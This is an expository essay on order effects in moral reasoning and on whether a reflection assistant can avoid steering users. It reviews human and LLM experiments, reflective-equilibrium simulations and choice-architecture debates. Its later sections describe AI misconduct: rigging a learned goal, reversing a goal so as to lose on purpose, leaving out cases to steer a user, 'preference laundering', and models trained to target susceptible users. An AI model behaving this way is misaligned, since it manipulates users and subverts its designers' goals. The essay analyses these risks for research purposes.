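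In Study 1, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than from a human with a PhD in philosophy made no significant difference. The researchers randomized the order of the dilemmas to even out any order effects, but did not study those effects.

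Study 2 varied the quality of an AI's earlier messages rather than the order of its messages. Before giving its advice on the dilemma, the AI answered questions from the 490 participants, either helpfully or absurdly. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance sessions to one participant whose teammates were not doing their share of a group project. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the absurd AI's advice −33 on average and the helpful AI's 38. Yet the later advice on the dilemma changed people's answers about as much in both groups. An earlier part of the conversation can strongly affect what people think of an AI without noticeably affecting how much its next message influences them.

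In Study 3, 663 people gave an answer, received selfish advice and answered again. The advice came with good reasons, with ridiculous ones (such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated) or with no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma. Answers became about 7 points more selfish after advice without reasons and about 7 points less selfish after advice with ridiculous reasons. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it seems obviously wrong. The study could have missed a small advantage for good reasons, but probably not a large one.

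An assistant that never makes recommendations avoids the plain form of this deference, but users may still guess what it thinks from its questions. If it challenges the woman every time she approves of diverting the trolley and moves on whenever she disapproves, she could reasonably take this as a recommendation.

### AI teammates in a group discussion

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, studied an AI that joins a discussion as a member. They recruited 217 university students to discuss how to program a self-driving car that can save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The options were to swerve, to stay on course or to let the car choose at random. Students made a choice alone, discussed the case for ten minutes in a group of three, and chose again. Some groups had three students. In the others, the third member was an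 AI based on GPT-5, which either supported the others and sought agreement or questioned their ideas. The researchers hid that it was an AI, and most students did not notice.

After the discussion, 20.5% of the students changed their choice. The estimated chance of changing was 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive AI and 17% in the human groups. These estimates were so imprecise that the differences could be due to chance. A student's first choice predicted a change much better than the type of discussion did, and those who had first chosen randomization were the most likely to change.

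The supportive AI did affect how people argued. On average, 86% of a student's claims in those groups came with a reason or a qualification, compared with 76% in the human groups. The better arguments did not noticeably change what people decided, which fits the finding in *Beyond argumentation* that moderation did not depend on argument quality.

Students discussed only one dilemma, so the order of cases could not vary. The order of arguments varied, but not in a controlled way. The AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, and students could raise any point whenever they liked. Researchers can't use these differences in order to measure an order effect, because groups that saw an argument early also differed from other groups in what they had said before it.

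### The missing experiment

Other recent experiments have varied the order of their material only to keep order from distorting the results. In the laboratory study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants went through eight rounds in random order and answered a follow-up questionnaire about two weeks later. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) is more relevant because it used the Switch and Push cases and balanced their order across participants. Before people read the AI's counterarguments, 65% approved of sacrificing one person in Switch and 27% in Push. These figures combine both orders, so they do not show whether people approved less of Switch when it came after Push, as people usually do in experiments without AI.

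Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to discuss the same cases and arguments with an AI in different orders and then compares their final views. This would be harder to run than an experiment with a questionnaire. If the AI can respond freely, a different first case will lead to different answers and follow-up questions, so the two groups will end up discussing different material. Researchers could fix the material in advance, but the exchange would then be less like a real conversation. They could also let the conversations diverge and measure the total effect of the opening case, which would be more useful to a designer but would not isolate the effect of order.

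### Order and language models' own verdicts

An assistant built on a language model may introduce order effects of its own. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as loyalty, sanctity and not causing emotional harm, and had six levels of severity, which gave 30 sets of comparisons across the five models. The researchers then swapped the order of the two violations in every pair and asked again.

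In 26 of the 30 sets, the swap changed the model's ranking of the principles or where its answers failed to form a consistent ranking. In one set, the principle that Grok had ranked as the most serious to violate fell to second from last. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. The test is strict, since two neighbouring principles changing places counts as a different ranking. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and models that reason before answering might do better.

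When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking. For at least three of them, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. A developer who looks only at averages could therefore conclude that a model has stable moral priorities, even though its answers in any one conversation depend on the order.

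The type of question also affects how stable models are. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios. Training the model on moral arguments that it had scored itself reduced this to 6.6%, and showing the untrained model four selected examples reduced it to 2.1%. But the trained model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. The examples also reduced this tendency, but they led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5. A model can therefore become less sensitive to order without becoming a better judge of moral questions.

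Models can be more sensitive to order than people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with about 600 people in scenarios about men and women in different professions. Order significantly affected both models' ratings but not the people's. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models assigned blame differently in everyday conflicts from Reddit depending on whether they had to give the verdict or the explanation first.

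#### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Most of these tests changed the order within a single question. In a conversation, the model's earlier answers remain in the text it processes, so they can affect later ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 versions of language models a series of questions about healthcare decisions, either all in one session or each in a separate session. When the models had to allocate treatment between two patients, they chose random allocation 83% of the time when the questions shared a session and 64% of the time when each had its own, so something earlier in the shared session made random allocation more common. The paper's main findings were the same in both formats.

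Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, examined how one answer affects the next in 22 models with publicly available weights. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question on the same subject. The two conversations differed only in that word, so any difference in the second answer must have come from it. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer shifted some second answers towards it and others away from it, much like transfer and contrast in people.

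Armstrong traced most of this influence to a single pattern of activity inside each model. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect. But the same pattern could have opposite effects on the next answer, depending on the model's size and training. In one model, changing only the standing instructions reversed the pattern's effect on later answers. The questions were about activities, foods, animals and social groups, so the size of the effect on moral dilemmas is unknown. Still, a developer who finds that a model's earlier answers shift its later ones in one direction can't assume that the direction will stay the same after the instructions are rewritten.

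In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tried to test whether a model's answers follow the question-order equality found in opinion surveys. The test did not work well because the small model gave almost the same answer every time for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. In some pairs, reversing the order changed a near-certain answer to its opposite. In a group of people, an order effect usually changes only some answers. If a widely used assistant behaved like this model, everyone who raised the cases in one order could get the opposite verdict from everyone who raised them in the other.

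A reflection assistant does not state its verdicts, but they could still affect which of the user's claims it treats as weak. If discussing Push makes a model more critical of diverting the trolley, it might question the woman's approval of Switch more persistently. She would then face the model's order effect as well as her own. None of these tests examined the questions that models ask, so whether this happens is unknown.

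### Adaptive questioning

In adaptive questioning, a system uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question. A language model does this informally when it follows up on an answer. Researchers studying people's moral preferences have used more precise methods, often asking which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined when these methods work. Researchers usually assume that a person gives each patient x a score u(x), based on features such as age or years on the waiting list, and prefers patient x to patient y when u(x) > u(y). The system is designed to estimate these scores from as few answers as possible.

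Suppose the AI is estimating how many extra years of life for one patient would outweigh the fact that another patient has a child to support, and the answer is between 0 and 16. It first asks about a difference of 8 years. If the person still chooses the parent, it asks about 12. Each answer halves the range, so four answers narrow it to a one-year range.

This method is efficient because it never returns to a range it has ruled out, but this also means it can't correct for a misleading answer. For example, a person who would normally set the limit at four years might choose the parent in the first question because the previous case was about an orphan. The system would then search only between 8 and 16 years, so later answers could bring its estimate down to about 8 but no lower. Better methods assign probabilities to many possible sets of preferences and choose questions that would distinguish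 between them. They can recover from a misleading answer, though they may need more questions to do so.

Keswani and colleagues point out that adaptive methods usually assume that preferences are stable and do not depend on the sequence of questions. They simulated people who violated such assumptions and compared two adaptive methods with asking random questions. When preferences changed partway through and there were few features, the probability-based adaptive method recovered and soon did better than random questions. When the change was drastic and there were many features, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they still relied on answers from before the change. The simulated people's answers did not depend on which case had come just before, so the simulations do not show how well adaptive methods work when there is transfer or contrast.

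A system of this kind also asks the questions that reveal the most about a person, whereas a reflection assistant should ask the ones that most help the person think. A question about two patients she finds almost equally deserving may be ideal for learning about her, but it may tire her without helping her think.

### People who answer differently on different days

People do not always give the same answer to the same moral question, even when the facts stay the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in the first study and 82 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs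 harder to recognize.

When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals almost never changed their answer. In the second study, their answers to these pairs were at least 99% consistent, but for the controversial pairs they gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Across both studies, instability on controversial pairs was around 10% to 18%. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of people changed their answer to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

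People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult or took longer to answer. This is a problem for adaptive questioning, in which the system often chooses pairs where it can't predict the answer. These are likely to include the pairs the person finds hardest, so the system may rely most on the answers most likely to change.

The study does not show why people changed their answers. The order of the patients and features may have contributed, but mood, inattention or a real change of mind may have too. The woman in the example therefore could not discover an order effect by repeating the conversation a week later with Push first, because her verdict on Switch might have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

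Later researchers also asked people to explain their choices. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants first said which features of a kidney patient should matter. The human interviewer then adapted the first case to their answers, presenting two patients who differed in only two of those features, with one feature favouring each patient. Participants therefore began with a conflict between things they had just called important. The next two pairs were the same for everyone, which makes the answers easier to compare, but the different first cases could account for some of the differences between those answers.

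## Whether longer reflection ends in the same place whatever the order

The participants in these experiments spent minutes on a handful of cases. Someone who kept thinking about morality for years might eventually consider every case and argument an assistant could have raised. If she would then hold the same view whatever order they came in, the assistant's choice of order would affect only how she got there. If not, what she considered first could still shape her view however long she kept thinking. No experiment on order has lasted long enough to test this, so most of the evidence comes from thought experiments and computer models of reasoning.

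### Values after ideal reflection

On one popular view, a person should value whatever she would value after ideal reflection, with full information and as much time as she needed. Philosophers call these her idealized values. The view explains how someone can be wrong about her own values even if no moral facts exist independently of what people think. If a woman wants to spend $10,000 on a piano but would rather use the money to save several lives after vividly imagining what that means, buying the piano would be a mistake by her own standards.

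This only works if ideal reflection has a single result. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is attracted to the view, worried that it may not. Suppose two versions of the same person learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences, but in different orders. They may end up valuing very different things. Ordinary life often works this way. Someone falls in love, moves to another city and reads the books her new friends recommend, and the values she forms there affect how she responds to what she reads later.

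She could try to choose the right order herself, but Carlsmith points out that her preference might depend on which books she had already read, and in what order. Asking her idealized self would not help either, because people tend to approve of the process of reflection that gave them their values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had helped her see the truth. If her values are whatever reflection produces, she has no independent standard for deciding which reaction is right.

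### Copies who meet the same ideas in different orders

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor (2022) asks what ideal reflection would involve in practice. Gloor imagines a person in a comfortable retreat, advised by a superintelligent AI that knows moral philosophy and tries to be neutral. The person can also run simulations of herself. One copy might read the philosopher Peter Singer before discovering LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, while another discovers the forum first. The copies can then report their conclusions, or she can let one of them choose her values.

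These copies would let her find out what she would have thought after the other sequence, which no participant in an order experiment can do. If they all agreed, she could stop worrying about the orders she had tried. If they disagreed, she would know that order mattered but not which copy to trust, and the order in which she read their reports could also influence her.

Gloor lists order among the judgment calls that anyone designing a reflection procedure has to make, along with whether the person reflecting should have company, whether she should enhance her own mind, and how the adviser should word its guidance. Gloor also suggests how order could have a lasting effect. Suppose a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings them into equilibrium with everything she knows so far. A principle she adopts early will go through more of these rounds, so she will find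 it harder to give up when she hears the best argument against it.

If small changes in the reflection procedure would lead a person to different values, Gloor calls her values under-defined, meaning that nothing about her determines which set is really hers. She could accept this, or commit to some convictions before hearing every argument. Gloor thinks there is no correct time to commit. Committing early risks ignoring an argument she has not heard, but waiting is also a commitment, because it means trusting the procedure more than the convictions she already has.

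### A small model of path dependence

A simple model can show how someone who considers all the same cases may still end up in different places. It uses Switch, Push and Drop, the case in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the vehicle's path. Assume that a woman has the same first reaction to each case whenever she meets it: Switch seems permissible to her, while Drop and Push seem wrong. She knows two simple principles and a more complicated one:

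- **Numbers:** killing one person to save several is permissible.
- **Prohibition:** killing one person to save several is wrong.
- **Double effect:** it is permissible if the death is a side effect and wrong if the death is the means.

She follows three rules. She accepts the simplest principle that fits the cases she has judged so far. From then on, she gives the verdict this principle requires and rejects any reaction that conflicts with it. She never reopens an earlier judgment.

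| | Switch, then Drop, then Push | Push, then Drop, then Switch |
|---|---|---|
| First case | Switch seems permissible, so she accepts Numbers | Push seems wrong, so she accepts Prohibition |
| Second case | Drop seems wrong, but Numbers allows it, so she approves | Drop seems wrong and Prohibition agrees, so she disapproves |
| Third case | Push seems wrong, but Numbers allows it, so she approves | Switch seems permissible, but Prohibition forbids it, so she disapproves |
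| End point | All three acts are permissible | All three acts are wrong |

She has the same reactions to the same cases in both orders, yet she ends up approving of everything in one and of nothing in the other. More cases of this kind would not help, because she would make each one fit the principle she already had. She also never reaches double effect, the only principle that fits all three of her reactions.

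Suppose the last rule is changed so that, after the third case, she reopens all her judgments, sets her principle aside and compares each principle with her original reactions. Numbers fits one of them, Prohibition fits two and double effect fits all three. She therefore adopts double effect in either order, because her final choice depends on all her reactions, no matter when she had them.

Reopening would not always be enough. Suppose she considers the Loop case instead of Drop. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, and the one person's body stops the trolley. If diverting the trolley there seems permissible to her, no principle on her list fits all three of her reactions. Numbers fits her reactions to Switch and Loop, and double effect fits her reactions to Switch and Push, so the two principles tie. If she breaks the tie by trusting her reaction to whichever of Loop and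 Push she met first, the order of the cases again determines which principle she chooses.

The model also assumes that order does not affect her first reactions, although the experiments suggest that it often does. If considering Push first made Switch seem wrong too, Prohibition would fit all her reactions, and she would find nothing to correct when she reconsidered her judgments. The model does not describe how most people behave either, since it predicts that someone who begins with Switch will approve of pushing. It shows only that hearing every case does not guarantee the same end point, and that a person's willingness to revise can matter more than how much she hears.

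### What computer models have found

Some critics of reflective equilibrium, including Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson, have argued that its result depends on the path taken. Philosophers have recently begun to test such claims with simulations.

#### One case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model that resembles the first version of the example above. Each case has five features that are either present or absent, such as whether a threat succeeds. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it and still fall under the principle. Simulated agents consider one case at a time. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can change the central example, change the limit, drop the intuition or postpone the case. Once an agent has accepted or rejected a case, that judgment stays fixed and restricts later changes to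 the principle.

In each simulation, ten agents reflected separately. When they began with different principles, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. They reached far fewer when they shared a starting principle, a usual way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features and the order of the cases. Even then they could diverge, because small random differences in how they handled one conflict affected what they could do later. Seeing the cases in different orders increased the divergence, but sharing a starting principle reduced it more than sharing an order did.

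In these simulations, agents with intuitions about more cases diverged more, since each conflict was another point at which they could take different paths. In most runs, though, the intuitions followed no pattern. When Baumgaertner and Lassiter made them cluster around a key feature, agents converged more often, but only if they had few intuitions.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter kept agents' earlier judgments fixed to guarantee that every agent would reach some equilibrium. They did not test what would happen if agents could revise those judgments, so their results are good evidence that order can matter for people who never revisit their judgments, but weaker evidence about people who do.

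#### Everything at once

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, take the other approach. In their model, a person has a set of judgments C and a theory T, which is a set of principles. She began with the judgments C₀. The model gives each combination a score:

Z = a × account(C, T) + s × systematicity(T) + f × faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account measures how well the theory agrees with her present judgments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when she has given up fewer of her original judgments. The weights a, s and f add up to 1 and determine how much each consideration matters.

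The person first finds the theory that scores best with her current judgments, then the judgments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process has to stop because no change lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and judgments.

Longer reflection can end in different places. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues' model, a person accepts five claims. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth, while a rival principle does equally well with a different three. The two principles contradict each other, so she can't adopt both. The model chooses one at random, and either choice leads to an end point with the highest possible score. If she starts by denying one of the five claims, the principles no longer tie, and there is only one best end point.

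Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran this model from 26,000 starting points. None of them involved real moral questions, because the claims were placeholders without content and a computer generated the arguments at random. Freivogel counted only full equilibria, in which the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the person's judgments and nothing more. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. Freivogel also compared pairs of people who faced the same arguments but started with different judgments. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single end point, 648 (27%) reached the same one.

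The 77% does not show that order makes no difference to most people, because the simulated people never consider one case before another. Each step reconsiders all the judgments or all the possible theories together, so, as Freivogel notes, path dependence can arise in this model only from ties. The 77% resemble the woman in the small model after she has reopened everything, and the remaining 23% resemble her when she faces a tie.

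Real people can't reconsider everything at once. Even seven claims, each of which a person can accept, deny or leave open, allow 2,186 possible sets of judgments, not counting the empty one. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a single principle about precaution that would need more than a hundred claims, which allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Anyone reflecting on a question of that size has to work through it piece by piece. That makes real reflection more like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, except that people can return to at least some of their earlier judgments.

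### Whether real reflection converges

None of these models shows that human reflection diverges. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* leaves open whether each person's reflection converges or depends on accidents, such as the order in which she encounters philosophical arguments. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, an online comment, adds that some people might never settle and might keep moving between several views as they revisit old arguments.

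One reason to expect convergence is that a perfectly rational person would give each consideration the same weight no matter when she learned it. If order effects come from forgetting or neglecting part of a case, someone with enough time could correct them. In the experiment that let people revise their first answer, a single chance to revise narrowed the gap in Switch ratings, which gives this some support. Further chances might close the gap, but people might keep the judgments they had already declined to change.

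Other evidence is less encouraging. A forced delay and instructions to reflect did not reduce the order effect among philosophers, and those who said their opinions on such cases were already stable were just as susceptible. But nobody knows how many of them had deliberately reconsidered their early judgments, or in what order they had first met the cases. A better test would be to assign students to study the same cases in different orders over a course, ask them to revisit their judgments, and question them again years later.

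### What a moral realist can say

A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone concludes about them, can answer Carlsmith's worry. If one order leads a person to conclude that diverting the trolley is permissible and another leads her to conclude that it is wrong, at least one conclusion is false. The divergence then comes from a fault in her reasoning or evidence and does not show that her values are under-defined.

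This answer explains what is wrong with divergence, but it doesn't show which path to trust. Both may have ended in error, as they would have in the small model if double effect were true. The realist can at least advise the person to look for the mistake by reopening her judgments and checking what she overlooked on each path. Someone who thinks that reflection itself determines what a person should value can follow the same advice, but can't call either result an error if two careful processes still disagree at the end.

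Lasting divergence could also count against some forms of realism. Gloor argues that if moral facts are ordinary features of the world and are to make a practical difference, well-informed and careful people should agree about them after ideal reflection. Realists who think the truth may be harder to recognize do not predict this agreement. The existing experiments provide little evidence about this dispute, because answering a questionnaire for a few minutes is very different from ideal reflection.

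### Whether partial agreement is enough

A person may not need reflection to lead to a single end point. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of the people someone could become through reflection would want to torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks. If nearly all of these possible selves agree that something is wrong, the person can rely on that conclusion even though the selves disagree about other things.

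Freivogel's simulations support a modest version of this reply. Only 7% of the pairs began with judgments that were compatible, meaning they could be combined without contradiction, but 31% of the pairs of end points were compatible. In another test, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting judgments in 30 networks of arguments. In a typical network, 870 of these sets led to a total of only 22 different full equilibria. The preference for a systematic theory seems to explain much of this narrowing, since it rules out theories that need many principles to explain little.

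But 22 end points can still disagree about a great deal. In all 30 networks, every claim was accepted at some end point and denied at another. This is partly because Freivogel included every consistent starting point, however strange. A real person begins with particular judgments and would have fewer possible end points. From a single starting point, every claim was accepted at some end point and denied at another in only 8 of 30,879 simulations.

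How much partial agreement between end points helps a person depends on whether it covers the question she is asking. In most of the trolley experiments, order changed judgments of Switch far more than judgments of Push. If long reflection preserved this pattern, she might conclude that pushing is wrong whatever the order, while her conclusion about whether to pull the lever might still depend on it.

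## Whether an assistant that must choose an order can avoid steering

If even long reflection may leave the woman's verdict on Switch dependent on which case she met first, the assistant can't assume that more thinking will undo its choice of order. It could still try to choose without favouring any conclusion. A simple argument suggests that this is impossible:

1. The assistant must present the cases in some order.
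2. The order affects what the person concludes.
3. So whichever order the assistant chooses, its choice affects what she concludes.
4. So no assistant is neutral.

The argument is modeled on one that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made about what they later called choice architecture, the design of the settings in which people choose. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria director whose customers take more of the food they see early in the line. She could arrange the food at random, to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or to give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler object to the last option that if the arrangement has a large effect on what customers take, they may have no earlier preference for her to follow. They conclude that she should arrange the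 food for her customers' good and leave them free to take something else.

A reflection assistant is supposed to take something like the director's last option, since its purpose is to help the woman work out her own view. It faces the same difficulty, as even Gloor's neutral adviser would. If she would approve of diverting the trolley after one order and reject it after another, she may not have a verdict of her own for the assistant to uncover.

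Step 2 is too strong. Order seldom changes judgments of Push much, and many people would give the same verdict on Switch in either order. The argument therefore shows only that the choice of order affects what some people conclude about some cases. A larger problem is that "neutral" in step 4 could mean several things.

### Effect, foresight and purpose

Someone who denies that an assistant is neutral might mean any of these claims:

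- The assistant's choice of order has an effect on the user's conclusion.
- The assistant or its developer foresees that effect.
- The assistant chooses the order for the sake of that effect.

The argument establishes the claim about effects, within the limits just described. To establish foresight, it would also need the premise that someone can predict which way the order will move the user. Even then, it would not establish purpose, which steering requires, so it does not show that every assistant steers.

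One way to test whether an assistant chose an order to influence people's judgments is to ask whether it would have chosen the same order if the effect were reversed. An assistant that opens with Switch because the case is easier to explain would still open with it, but one that does so because people then tend to approve of diverting the trolley would open with Push instead.

Experiments suggest that chatbots can influence people's values even when nobody intends it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), conversations with three different language models shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns, although the conversations did not mention values. The shift had faded by the next task. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by contrast, was designed to persuade, and its effects on moral judgment persisted. *Influencing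 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes deliberate attempts to make people's stated preferences fit the assumptions of a training method. In some settings, changing the wording of the question was enough to do this.

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) argue that foresight matters almost as much as purpose. They compare two cafeteria managers. Carolyn can predict fairly well what customers will take under every layout available to her, while Naïve Bill understands the effect of only one. If Bill uses that layout, a customer who dislikes being influenced can complain, because Bill could have chosen another. Carolyn can predict the effects of any layout she picks, including the one she inherited, so she has no such alternative. Ivanković and Moles conclude that she is responsible for which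 layout she picks, but that nobody can blame her merely for picking one with its effects in mind.

Ivanković and Moles also think that reliable prediction makes the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it much less important. They rely partly on experiments by Joshua Knobe, in which people often described a merely foreseen harm as intentional. But, as they acknowledge, people usually did not say the same about foreseen benefits, so the experiments may be better evidence about blame than about intention. Anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect also has a general reason to resist their view. It seems more reasonable to conclude that an assistant that can foresee the effect of an order needs a good reason for choosing it, but that foreseeing the effect does not by itself amount to steering.

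Whether an assistant resembles Carolyn or Bill depends on the cases. The usual effect of Push on Switch is well known, so a developer who has read the research can't claim not to know it. For most other moral questions, nobody knows the direction of the effect, and the mixed results of the legal experiments suggest that developers can't predict it just by reading the cases. Companies that run assistants could learn much more from the conversations they record, and would then have Carolyn's responsibilities.

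### The child who asks one parent

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) put these ideas in mathematical form. They consider an agent that learns its goal while acting, and ask how far its actions can affect what it learns. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores each possible course of events.

In their main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer determines the goal. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the child will score 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 point if it is medicine. A child who cares only about the final score therefore has a reason to prefer that the parent answer "banker".

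A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control. The learner's actions can then reveal the goal but can't change it. In symbols, there must be some fixed rule P(R | μ), which gives the probability of each goal R in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of everything the learner has done and observed, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. The history matters only as evidence about which world the learner is in.

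A process is unriggable if nothing the learner does can shift the expected goal, which is the average of the possible goals weighted by their probabilities. If some way of behaving would shift it, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to influence. Armstrong and colleagues show this by changing what the child knows about the parents:

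- **The parents agree.** Either both will say "banker" or both will say "doctor", with equal probability. Asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- **Any combination is equally likely.** Each parent may say either thing, whatever the other says. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
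- **The parents are known to disagree.** The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

When any combination of the parents' answers is equally likely, the child can influence which goal turns out to be right. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child had no influence, the probability that banking is the right goal in this world would be the same whichever parent the child asked. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking, which is possible only if the probability is 1 in every world where she would say "banker", including this one. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, which requires the probability to be 0. The probability can't be both 1 and 0, so the child must have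 influence.

A learner that can rig its goal may accept a guaranteed loss to do so. If asking the mother took away one point whatever the career, the child who knows that the parents disagree would still ask her, because 9 points are better than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a program on a small grid with the two parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the program learned to ask neither and go straight for the money. This scored 4.9 points with the career still undecided, but −0.1 under the goal it would have learned from either parent. An assistant with a stake in the user's verdict could similarly leave out a case that it expects to settle the question against its preference.

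### Predicting the user

The example carries over to the order of cases almost exactly. Asking the mother corresponds to opening with Switch, asking the father to opening with Push, and the answer to the user's final verdict on diverting the trolley. Users then come in four kinds, one for each combination of parents' answers:

| User | Verdict on Switch if Switch comes first | Verdict on Switch if Push comes first | Matching answers from the parents |
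|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | Approves | Approves | Both say "banker" |
| Always disapproves | Disapproves | Disapproves | Both say "doctor" |
| Changes in the usual direction | Approves | Disapproves | Mother "banker", father "doctor" |
| Changes in the unusual direction | Disapproves | Approves | Mother "doctor", father "banker" |

If a user would give the same verdict in either order, the assistant can only discover that verdict, as when the parents agree. If the assistant considers all four kinds of user equally likely, neither order makes approval more probable, but its choice still decides the verdict of any user whose verdict depends on the order. If it knows that a user's verdict changes in the usual direction, it can choose that verdict by choosing which case to present first.

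The same woman could be in any of these situations, depending on what the assistant knows about her. The assistant's power to steer her therefore grows with its ability to predict her answers. Suppose that of 100 users, 50 always approve, 10 always disapprove, 30 show the usual order effect and approve only if Switch comes first, and 10 approve only if Push comes first. Opening with Switch produces 80 approvals, and opening with Push produces 60. An assistant that knows only these totals can move the result by 20 people. An assistant that recognizes each kind of user can choose each person's order and so produce anywhere from 50 to 90 approvals.

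Knowledge of individual users matters even more when both orders produce the same total. With 25 users of each kind, both orders produce 50 approvals, but an assistant that could tell the users apart could produce as few as 25 or as many as 75. For the same reason, a process that looks unriggable at the start of a conversation may be riggable, because the definition also requires that the learner be unable to shift the expected goal at any later stage. If an assistant can find out what kind of user it has during opening small talk and then choose the first case, the process is riggable from the start.

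Ivanković and Moles assume that a cafeteria manager can predict the behaviour of a crowd but not of a particular customer. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations has much more information about that individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such systems but warns that a model of a user's values and biases would also help the system manipulate that user. The paper describes a gradual form of this manipulation, "preference laundering", in which a system changes users' preferences to suit its own objectives and then appears merely to serve those preferences.

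Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can learn to single out susceptible users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of these users rewarded a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Recognizing them was easier than it would be in real life, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

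An assistant can use the usual direction of order effects in groups, but no published method yet predicts which individuals would change their verdict on a moral case. Predicting this is probably harder, since even philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no less susceptible to order.

### A fair coin and a reversed goal

An assistant may not be neutral enough even if it leaves the average verdict unchanged, as a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues suggests. A fair coin decides whether a program plays white or black and gives it the matching goal, so that it scores a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can press a button that swaps the two goals but not the sides, so that it scores a point if its opponent wins.

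Pressing the button leaves the probability of each goal at 50%, so the process is unriggable. But a program that has pressed it scores a point when its opponent wins, and losing a game on purpose is far easier than winning one. The program therefore has every reason to press the button, and it ends up pursuing the opposite of what its designers wanted even though the coin is fair.

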